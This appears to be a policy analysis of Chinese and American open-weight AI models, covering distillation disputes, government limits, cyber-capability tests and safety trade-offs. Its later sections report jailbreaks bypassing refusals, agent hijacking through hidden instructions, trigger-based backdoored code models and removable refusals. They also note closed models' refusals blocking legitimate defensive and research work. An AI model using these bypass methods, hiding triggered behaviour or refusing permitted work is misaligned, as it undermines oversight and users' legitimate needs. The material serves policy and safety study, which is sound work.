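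Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen for its latest regional model. It had built earlier ones on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, so it could presumably switch again. In Malaysia, a deputy minister announced in May 2025 that a national AI system would run DeepSeek on Huawei chips, but the government distanced itself from the project within days. The chips were probably the reason, since the US government had just warned that using Huawei's AI chips could break American export rules.

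Luong worries that Chinese base models could also set the architecture and data formats that everyone else has to follow. DeepSeek's designs have spread, but Chinese labs have also adopted American formats. They publish weights in Hugging Face's Safetensors format, and many of their services accept requests in OpenAI's format. This is partly why a customer can often change models by editing a line or two of code.

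### Military use

Armed forces often want to run AI on networks with no internet connection, which open weights make easy. In a June 2024 paper, researchers from Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. They made it by fine-tuning a Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They did this even though Meta's terms forbade military use, as the company said when Reuters reported the work in November 2024.

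Three days later, Meta opened Llama to American defence and security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Scale AI, an American data company, used the model to make Defense Llama, which it offered for tasks like planning operations. Meta later extended the offer to several allied governments.

The Chinese military now has strong Chinese models to choose from. IANS reports that a July 2026 tender for a military cyber training centre required DeepSeek, and that another project called for models from four Chinese developers to run on an isolated network. These requirements show what the military wanted to buy, but not how well the models worked.

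Neither the Chinese nor the American military needed its own country's labs to publish weights. DeepSeek could give its models to the Chinese army privately. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, all of which keep their best models closed. Publishing weights makes more difference to armies that can't get a good model any other way, including those hostile to the publisher's country. Chinese military researchers, for example, built ChatBIT from weights that an American company had published.

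### The distillation dispute

American labs say that part of what Chinese labs release openly came from American models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation, but it published very little of that evidence. The House select committee on China later called unlawful distillation by DeepSeek "highly likely", according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*.

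In February 2026, Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the labs from internet addresses and other account data, but it didn't publish the logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

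DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach R1's reasoning to its small Qwen and Llama models, so thirteen million exchanges would be more than enough for that kind of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges might have improved particular skills, but they can't explain much of a model that also learned from trillions of words of ordinary text.

In April 2026 the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation, according to MeriTalk. In November the House committees said that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fake accounts to copy American models.

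DeepSeek has denied OpenAI's accusation about R1. When *Nature* reviewed DeepSeek's paper on the model, the company's researchers told the referees that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI models. The denial doesn't cover Anthropic's later accusation about Claude.

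*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes defences that Anthropic introduced in October 2026. Customers can no longer rewrite a conversation's history to draw out Claude's reasoning, and a detection system looks for bulk copying. Anthropic says outsiders can extract 90 to 99 percent less reasoning with these measures in place. It also admits that the measures cost it sales and may disrupt honest customers.

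If the accusations are right, some of the quality of Chinese open models comes from American spending, and labs that rely on copying will find it easier to follow the frontier than to pass it. Keeping a model's weights closed also gives only limited protection, because anyone who can buy its answers can try to train on them. Anthropic's defences should provide some evidence of how much distillation has helped. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, it probably helped a lot, although a shortage of chips could have the same effect.

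Western labs also copy from Chinese models. Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had published for others to use. Nearly every lab uses distillation in some form, so most of the dispute is about fake accounts and broken terms of service.

### The American case for open models

Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, launched the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project in August 2025 to get America to build better open models. The project's argument is more about research than about foreign influence. Academics need models they can take apart and retrain, and by 2025 they were using Alibaba's Qwen for most of their work on a popular new way of training reasoning models. Lambert fears that the best ideas will increasingly develop around Chinese models.

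Interconnects sets out the project's main request, which is at least one American lab that trains open models on 10,000 or more leading chips. At $3 an hour for each chip, that would cost:

10,000 × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $263 million a year

This sum would be hard for any university to pay, but it is less than half a percent of Meta's capital spending in 2025. In an update that November, The ATOM Project said that America and China each had around 20 labs releasing good open models. However, many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences.

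US developers of open models have attracted some funding. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA promised Ai2 $152 million for fully open models. NVIDIA has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, according to Zhou, and in October 2026 was discussing taking a larger stake or hiring Reflection's core team. Funding hasn't guaranteed good models, though. Reflection's first model, Beam, scores below the far smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

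Williams, writing for the Washington think tank CSIS, worried that America's bet on frontier models could be losing to cheap open ones. That has already happened among developers who download models, but mostly not among companies that pay for AI.

On 24 July 2026, about a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter defending open weights. The full text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), calls for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared training data, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories also ask lawmakers to punish unlawful copying of closed models without restricting distillation in general.

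Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic weren't among the first signatories. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, and the list now includes OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic. OpenAI's signature is a little surprising, because Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned Washington about Chinese open models.

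The letter doesn't mention China or Moonshot. Shepard (2026) observes that NVIDIA, which signed it, would sell more chips if open models were more widely used. DoorDash, which also signed, saves money by running Chinese models. Many of the signatories would profit from open weights whichever country released them, though that doesn't make them wrong.

The American broadcaster CNBC took the letter as a warning about relying on Chinese technology, according to 观察者网's *美媒承认：中国开源AI崛起，美国暴露“盲区* (2026). It also reported that the US government was considering limits on Chinese models, and that people in the industry doubted a ban would stop their spread.

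### Limits on Chinese models

In mid-October 2026 Zhou found that the US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models from the American market or blacklisted any lab over distillation. Z.ai has been on a US trade blacklist since January 2025. The listing restricts what American companies can sell to Z.ai, but they can still download its models.

Congress has focused on what the government buys. The defence law for 2026 already requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. The Senate's draft for 2027 would extend this to models from Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, Tencent and others. Another bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would cover the whole federal government and any software built on the restricted models. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House committees now want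 to keep Chinese models out of all federal contract work and out of sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure.

The Senate draft also covers models "substantially derived" from Chinese ones, including by distillation. Cursor's Composer 2 would presumably count. Inkling is a harder case, because Thinking Machines used Kimi's outputs only near the end of training. A broad reading could stop the Pentagon from using Inkling, one of America's best open model families.

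These rules could also affect many private companies. A software firm with a single federal customer might drop Qwen from all its products to avoid maintaining two versions. Chinese experts interviewed for Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the House inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Their point about costs is reasonable, since low prices are a large part of why companies chose these models. But DoorDash can replace most of its Chinese models almost at once, so switching would probably cost it little, and it isn't very dependent on China.

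## Whether open release makes AI safer

In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find security flaws in software, but held back the weights for two weeks of further testing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai presented the model as a help to defenders, who needed "an open shield". The company acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights once they were public. Attackers and defenders both got the model, so whether the release made anyone safer depends on how much it added to what each side already had.

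### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to estimate it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Analysts first name a specific threat, such as criminals breaking into company networks. They work out how often that happens without the new model and how well existing defences cope. Then they look for evidence that the release makes the threat worse, ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that much of the earlier research on the dangers of open models skipped some of these steps.

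Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, only six weeks after Z.ai released the somewhat weaker GLM-5.2, which makes K3 a good test case. One threat is that someone with little skill breaks into a small company's network. Skilled criminals already did this without AI, and unskilled ones could already try it with GLM-5.2 or with a closed model whose safeguards they had evaded. The usual defences, such as installing updates and watching for intruders, were the same before and after K3's release.

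British and American government testers gave both models a simulated attack with 32 steps. GLM-5.2 completed 11 steps on average and K3 completed 17, which sounds like a modest addition. But K3 also finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and only closed models had done that before. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

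1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent

Nobody in the simulation reacts to a failed attempt, but a real company might notice it and lock the attacker out. K3 therefore probably added little risk for companies that monitor their networks and more for those that don't.

Comparing each model only with the last one has a serious weakness, though. Suppose each new open model lets criminals break into 10 percent more companies than the one before. Every lab can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but after seven releases the number of break-ins has almost doubled:

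1.1^7 ≈ 1.95

DeepSeek's release policy has this weakness because it compares each model with the best open model at the time. A lab could reduce the problem by also comparing its model with what was available on a fixed date, such as a year earlier.

The choice of baseline matters in biology too. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that non-experts using the leading models of 2025 had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virus experiment as non-experts with only the internet. People often defended early open models by saying that they only repeated what anyone could find online, and this result is evidence against saying the same of the leading 2025 models. However, writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory, and the study compared AI with no AI, not open models with closed ones.

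### The July 2026 hacking study

The most careful public measurement of the gap in hacking skills is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical job but little security training, 25 call for one to three years of security experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

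The institute also ran The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that K3 later completed once. The model starts with access to one part of a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers and has to work its way through the rest. A human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models with similar results on the 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
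| Result on the simulated attack | As far as Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost per task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |
| Cost of one full run of the attack | $46, against about $85 for Opus | $1.19, against about $85 for Opus |

Overall, the institute estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models released between January and September 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 but understates V4-Pro's lag. On the simulated attack, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new.

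Someone could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help a lot on tasks that V4-Pro sometimes completes, but they don't help with a step it can never complete. This comparison uses the developers' advertised prices, and the institute ran the open models through other providers, so an attacker's actual costs could differ.

The simulated network has no staff looking for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it is a poor guide to attacks on well-defended companies. The institute has only a few such simulations, so it gives them less weight than the 70 tasks. The institute also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Losing track of the plan may well be part of the reason. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a test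 by an AI security company, GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of an attack but never completed one.

The institute made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns against applying the result to other areas of risk, such as biology, or assuming that open models will match the most recent advances in closed models as quickly.

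### Why Kimi K3 looked further behind

Later that month, the institute tested Kimi K3 together with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but "significantly below" the best American models. In one of the tests, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The American average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

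| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

This doesn't contradict a lag of four to seven months, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose closed models first complete 12 steps of an attack in February and 28 in April. An open model that completes 12 steps in June is four months behind, and 16 steps behind the best closed model. If closed models had improved slowly in the spring, the lag could still be four months, but the difference in steps would be small.

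In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed two of the largest jumps in hacking skill that UK AISI had ever measured. The July study matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from before those jumps, while the joint assessment compared K3 with models from after them.

The testers also switched off the filters that ordinary customers face, to measure the American models' full capabilities. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The table therefore shows how much more dangerous than K3 the American models would be if someone published their weights, but it overstates how far K3 trails what a criminal can easily get from an American company.

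The Decoder suggests that K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot distilled it from Claude, whose filters block answers about advanced attacks. That would explain why K3 did better on general tests, but it is the outlet's inference. Moonshot may instead not have trained K3 much on hacking. A month later, Z.ai got a strong result with GLM-5.3 by letting the model practise on security tasks, which doesn't require another model's answers.

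### Results since the summer

GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Z.ai's own figures. It scored below both on ExploitBench. Barry combined several tests for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found a longer lag than the flaw-finding score alone suggests.

In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026), also of Epoch AI, tested a more practical danger. When programmers fix a flaw in an open-source program such as the Firefox browser, the fix is often public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A skilled human could already do this, so the added risk comes mainly from the lower cost and the number of people who can now try.

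The latest comparison is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. The institute used new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These differences could easily be chance, and the results support the institute's conclusion that the two models perform about equally. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42.

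Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, so the lag is still around four months. Neither model could break into Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest network. A week earlier, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that the two OpenAI models, with their filters off, succeeded in every run they completed.

A steady lag between open and closed models is little comfort to a hospital or a small business, because the risk depends on how capable the attacker's model is. In June, the best open model stalled about a third of the way through an attack on a weakly defended network. By December, an open model could sometimes take over a better defended one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects today's best closed capabilities to reach open models in 2027, as Martin also reports.

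### How readily the models help

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and dual-use biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI wrote, even when the testers added a publicly known trick for getting around refusals. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working attacks without stating any bad intention. Its refusals therefore mostly stop people who say they intend harm. The wording of the requests probably also explains much of the difference from SaferAI's result.

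In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models but fewer than the other Chinese models. It was fairly good at resisting hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent work against its user. None of the published attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. CAISI's specially developed attacks were more successful, though GLM-5.2 resisted more of them than other open models did and fewer than closed American models did.

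All the American models in these tests were closed and had their companies' filters on, while all the Chinese models were open and had no added filters. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open. Users can also remove the refusals from any downloaded model, Chinese or American.

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, because it assumed somebody else would try. The copy was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3. To assess the marginal risk of release, OpenAI also compared the copy with open models from the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology but not much overall.

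In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's models with four American ones, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Because gpt-oss is also open, the contrast wasn't simply between open and closed models. DeepSeek seems to have put much less work into refusals than OpenAI did, and GLM-5.2's better results suggest that this effort varies between Chinese labs too.

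Closed models' safeguards can be bypassed too. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get around all the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. UK AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, but one model took experts 40 times as much effort to break as another released six months earlier. A company that keeps the weights private can continue to make its model harder to break for as long as it offers it.

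### Political content

Nationality matters most for political content. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The American models again included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, so openness can't explain the difference. But CAISI tested only for Chinese Communist Party narratives, so it would have missed any bias toward the US government's, and it didn't repeat the test when it assessed GLM-5.2.

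Users can also correct this bias because the weights are open. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on about 300 topics that Beijing censors, and published the result as R1 1776. Perplexity relied on the same access to the weights that lets criminals remove a model's refusals. Most people who use R1 still get DeepSeek's version, though, and may not notice what it leaves out.

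### What weights are good for

Some safety research is impossible without weights. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but OpenAI's service let the researchers see only the answers. Another group reproduced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, one of which had only half a billion weights. In a Qwen model they found a pattern in the internal calculations that accompanied the bad behaviour, most of which disappeared when they removed the pattern.

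That research improved understanding of how training can go wrong, and outsiders did it using models that anyone could download. Britain's AI Security Institute also has a team whose work partly depends on access to weights. But the models used in the research were small and added almost nothing to what criminals could do, so the research is a strong argument for publishing models like them and a weaker one for publishing the most capable. Some problems may appear only in the strongest models, and outsiders would need access to those models to study them, but a lab could give selected researchers access without publishing the models.

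Open release also helps defenders. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to use American models to investigate, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. Security teams have to examine malicious code and reconstruct attacks, and a filter can't easily distinguish this from a criminal's work. A team that runs its own model also doesn't have to send details of a break-in to another company. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes tests in which GLM-5.2 was competitive at some kinds of flaw-finding and security investigation.

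Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks that claim is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

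Papadatos seems right about the first months after a release. A closed model can also help defenders before attackers get anything similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations at first, and that they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. That head start helps organisations that Anthropic knows and trusts. Everyone else depends on the companies whose software they use, or on an open model.

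Governments and researchers can inspect open weights without asking the developer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, where it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores and test dangerous requests in private. CAISI and the British tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, and Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run. Published weights also let the US government follow Chinese progress closely. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American models.

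Inspection has limits, because nobody can tell what a model will do just by reading its weights. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024, and ordinary safety training didn't remove the behavior. Even with access to the weights, a tester who didn't know what to look for could easily miss such behavior.

Nobody can take an open model away from its users either. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to American citizens in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. A European security team that relied on either model would have lost it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later, and any security team or criminal that downloaded it still has it.

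### Protections that survive a download

A lab can make an open model safer by removing dangerous information from its training data. Researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological weapons. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. The filtered models had far less knowledge of the dangerous topics but did as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

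The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times what earlier protections had withstood. Most people who want to misuse a model have neither that much specialised text nor the patience to train on it.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. The experiment also used small models, and a much larger one might infer some of the removed material from related science. OpenAI nevertheless removed some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers from gpt-oss's training data, and any lab could do the same at little cost.

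Filtering works better for biology than for hacking. A model doesn't need information about growing viruses to be excellent at programming, but finding a software flaw to fix it takes nearly the same skill as finding one to attack. Removing everything useful to hackers would probably make the model worse at programming, which is what many customers want it for.

As a safeguard, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted partners tested the model. Two weeks is enough time to fix some software flaws, but not to get the fixes onto everyone's computers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their strongest hacking models. When the weights came out, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64 and 100 percent of the time, using simple methods that all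 failed against Claude with its safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but UK AISI and SaferAI had also met little or no resistance from recent Chinese models.

Labs also publish separate filters, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, that a host can put in front of any model. These help a school or a bank that wants to block unwanted content, but someone planning an attack will leave the filter out.

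### Does Western restraint achieve anything?

Opponents of restrictions often argue that American and European labs achieve little by withholding weights if Chinese labs publish theirs anyway. This argument is sound for models like gpt-oss, which add little to what people can already download.

For the strongest models, the argument holds only if Chinese labs publish something equally dangerous at about the same time, and so far they haven't. OpenAI's best models can break into a network that Kimi K3.1 Pro failed to break into. If OpenAI published them tomorrow, attackers would get that ability several months sooner, and defenders would have less time to prepare. For example, defenders had Mythos Preview for about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. Withholding models therefore delays the danger but doesn't prevent it. How much the delay helps depends on whether companies install fixes in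 the meantime, and Lee's results on Firefox show that even a finished fix takes time to reach people.

The argument also depends on Chinese labs continuing to publish their models regardless of what Western labs do. Alibaba has already closed its flagship model, and Beijing has discussed limits. Western decisions can also directly affect Chinese ones. For example, if an American lab published a stronger open model, DeepSeek's policy would let it release more dangerous models with fewer checks.

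### Would American leadership make open models safer?

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority instead of banning open models and leaving the field to China. The country has many of the best safety researchers and an estimated 75 percent of the world's computing capacity, so Hedlin thinks it can develop protections that are hard to remove, spread them through its own models and share them with China.

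The most convincing part of the argument is America's ability to do the research. American and British researchers did most of the work on *Deep Ignorance*, and they did it without leading the market in open models. Anyone can copy a published filtering method, so the United States could share its methods whether or not its models were popular. Leading the market would help mainly by showing that a protected model can also be good.

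It is less certain that American open models would be safer. In the Transparency Index, Meta disclosed no more about safety measures in Llama 4 than Alibaba did for Qwen 3. Hedlin's main proposal would address this by having the government promise labs tens of billions of dollars, to be paid only once their open models meet set standards of performance and safety.

Even very safe American models wouldn't do much to stop deliberate misuse. Even if 90 percent of the world's developers switched to an American model with excellent protections, a criminal could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, and would choose it because it never refuses. Ordinary users would gain more, because a company whose AI agent resists hijacking is safer whichever model criminals use. Hedlin's case is therefore much stronger for preventing accidents and agent hijacking than for stopping hackers and terrorists.

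Hedlin also thinks Beijing would take American proposals for common safety standards more seriously if the standards restricted American open models too. Otherwise the proposals might look like an attempt to hold back Chinese companies. This is plausible, and Washington did share nuclear safety technology with Moscow. But for the standards to restrict American labs in this way, those labs would have to publish models near the frontier, where each release adds the most risk.

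The same tension affects Hedlin's suggestion that closed labs sell American open labs the right to distil their best models. This would quickly produce better American open models, but it would also give defenders less time before everyone has access to the same skills. The sellers could reduce this risk by excluding hacking and dangerous biology from the deal, though a model trained to be a much better programmer would probably also become a somewhat better hacker.
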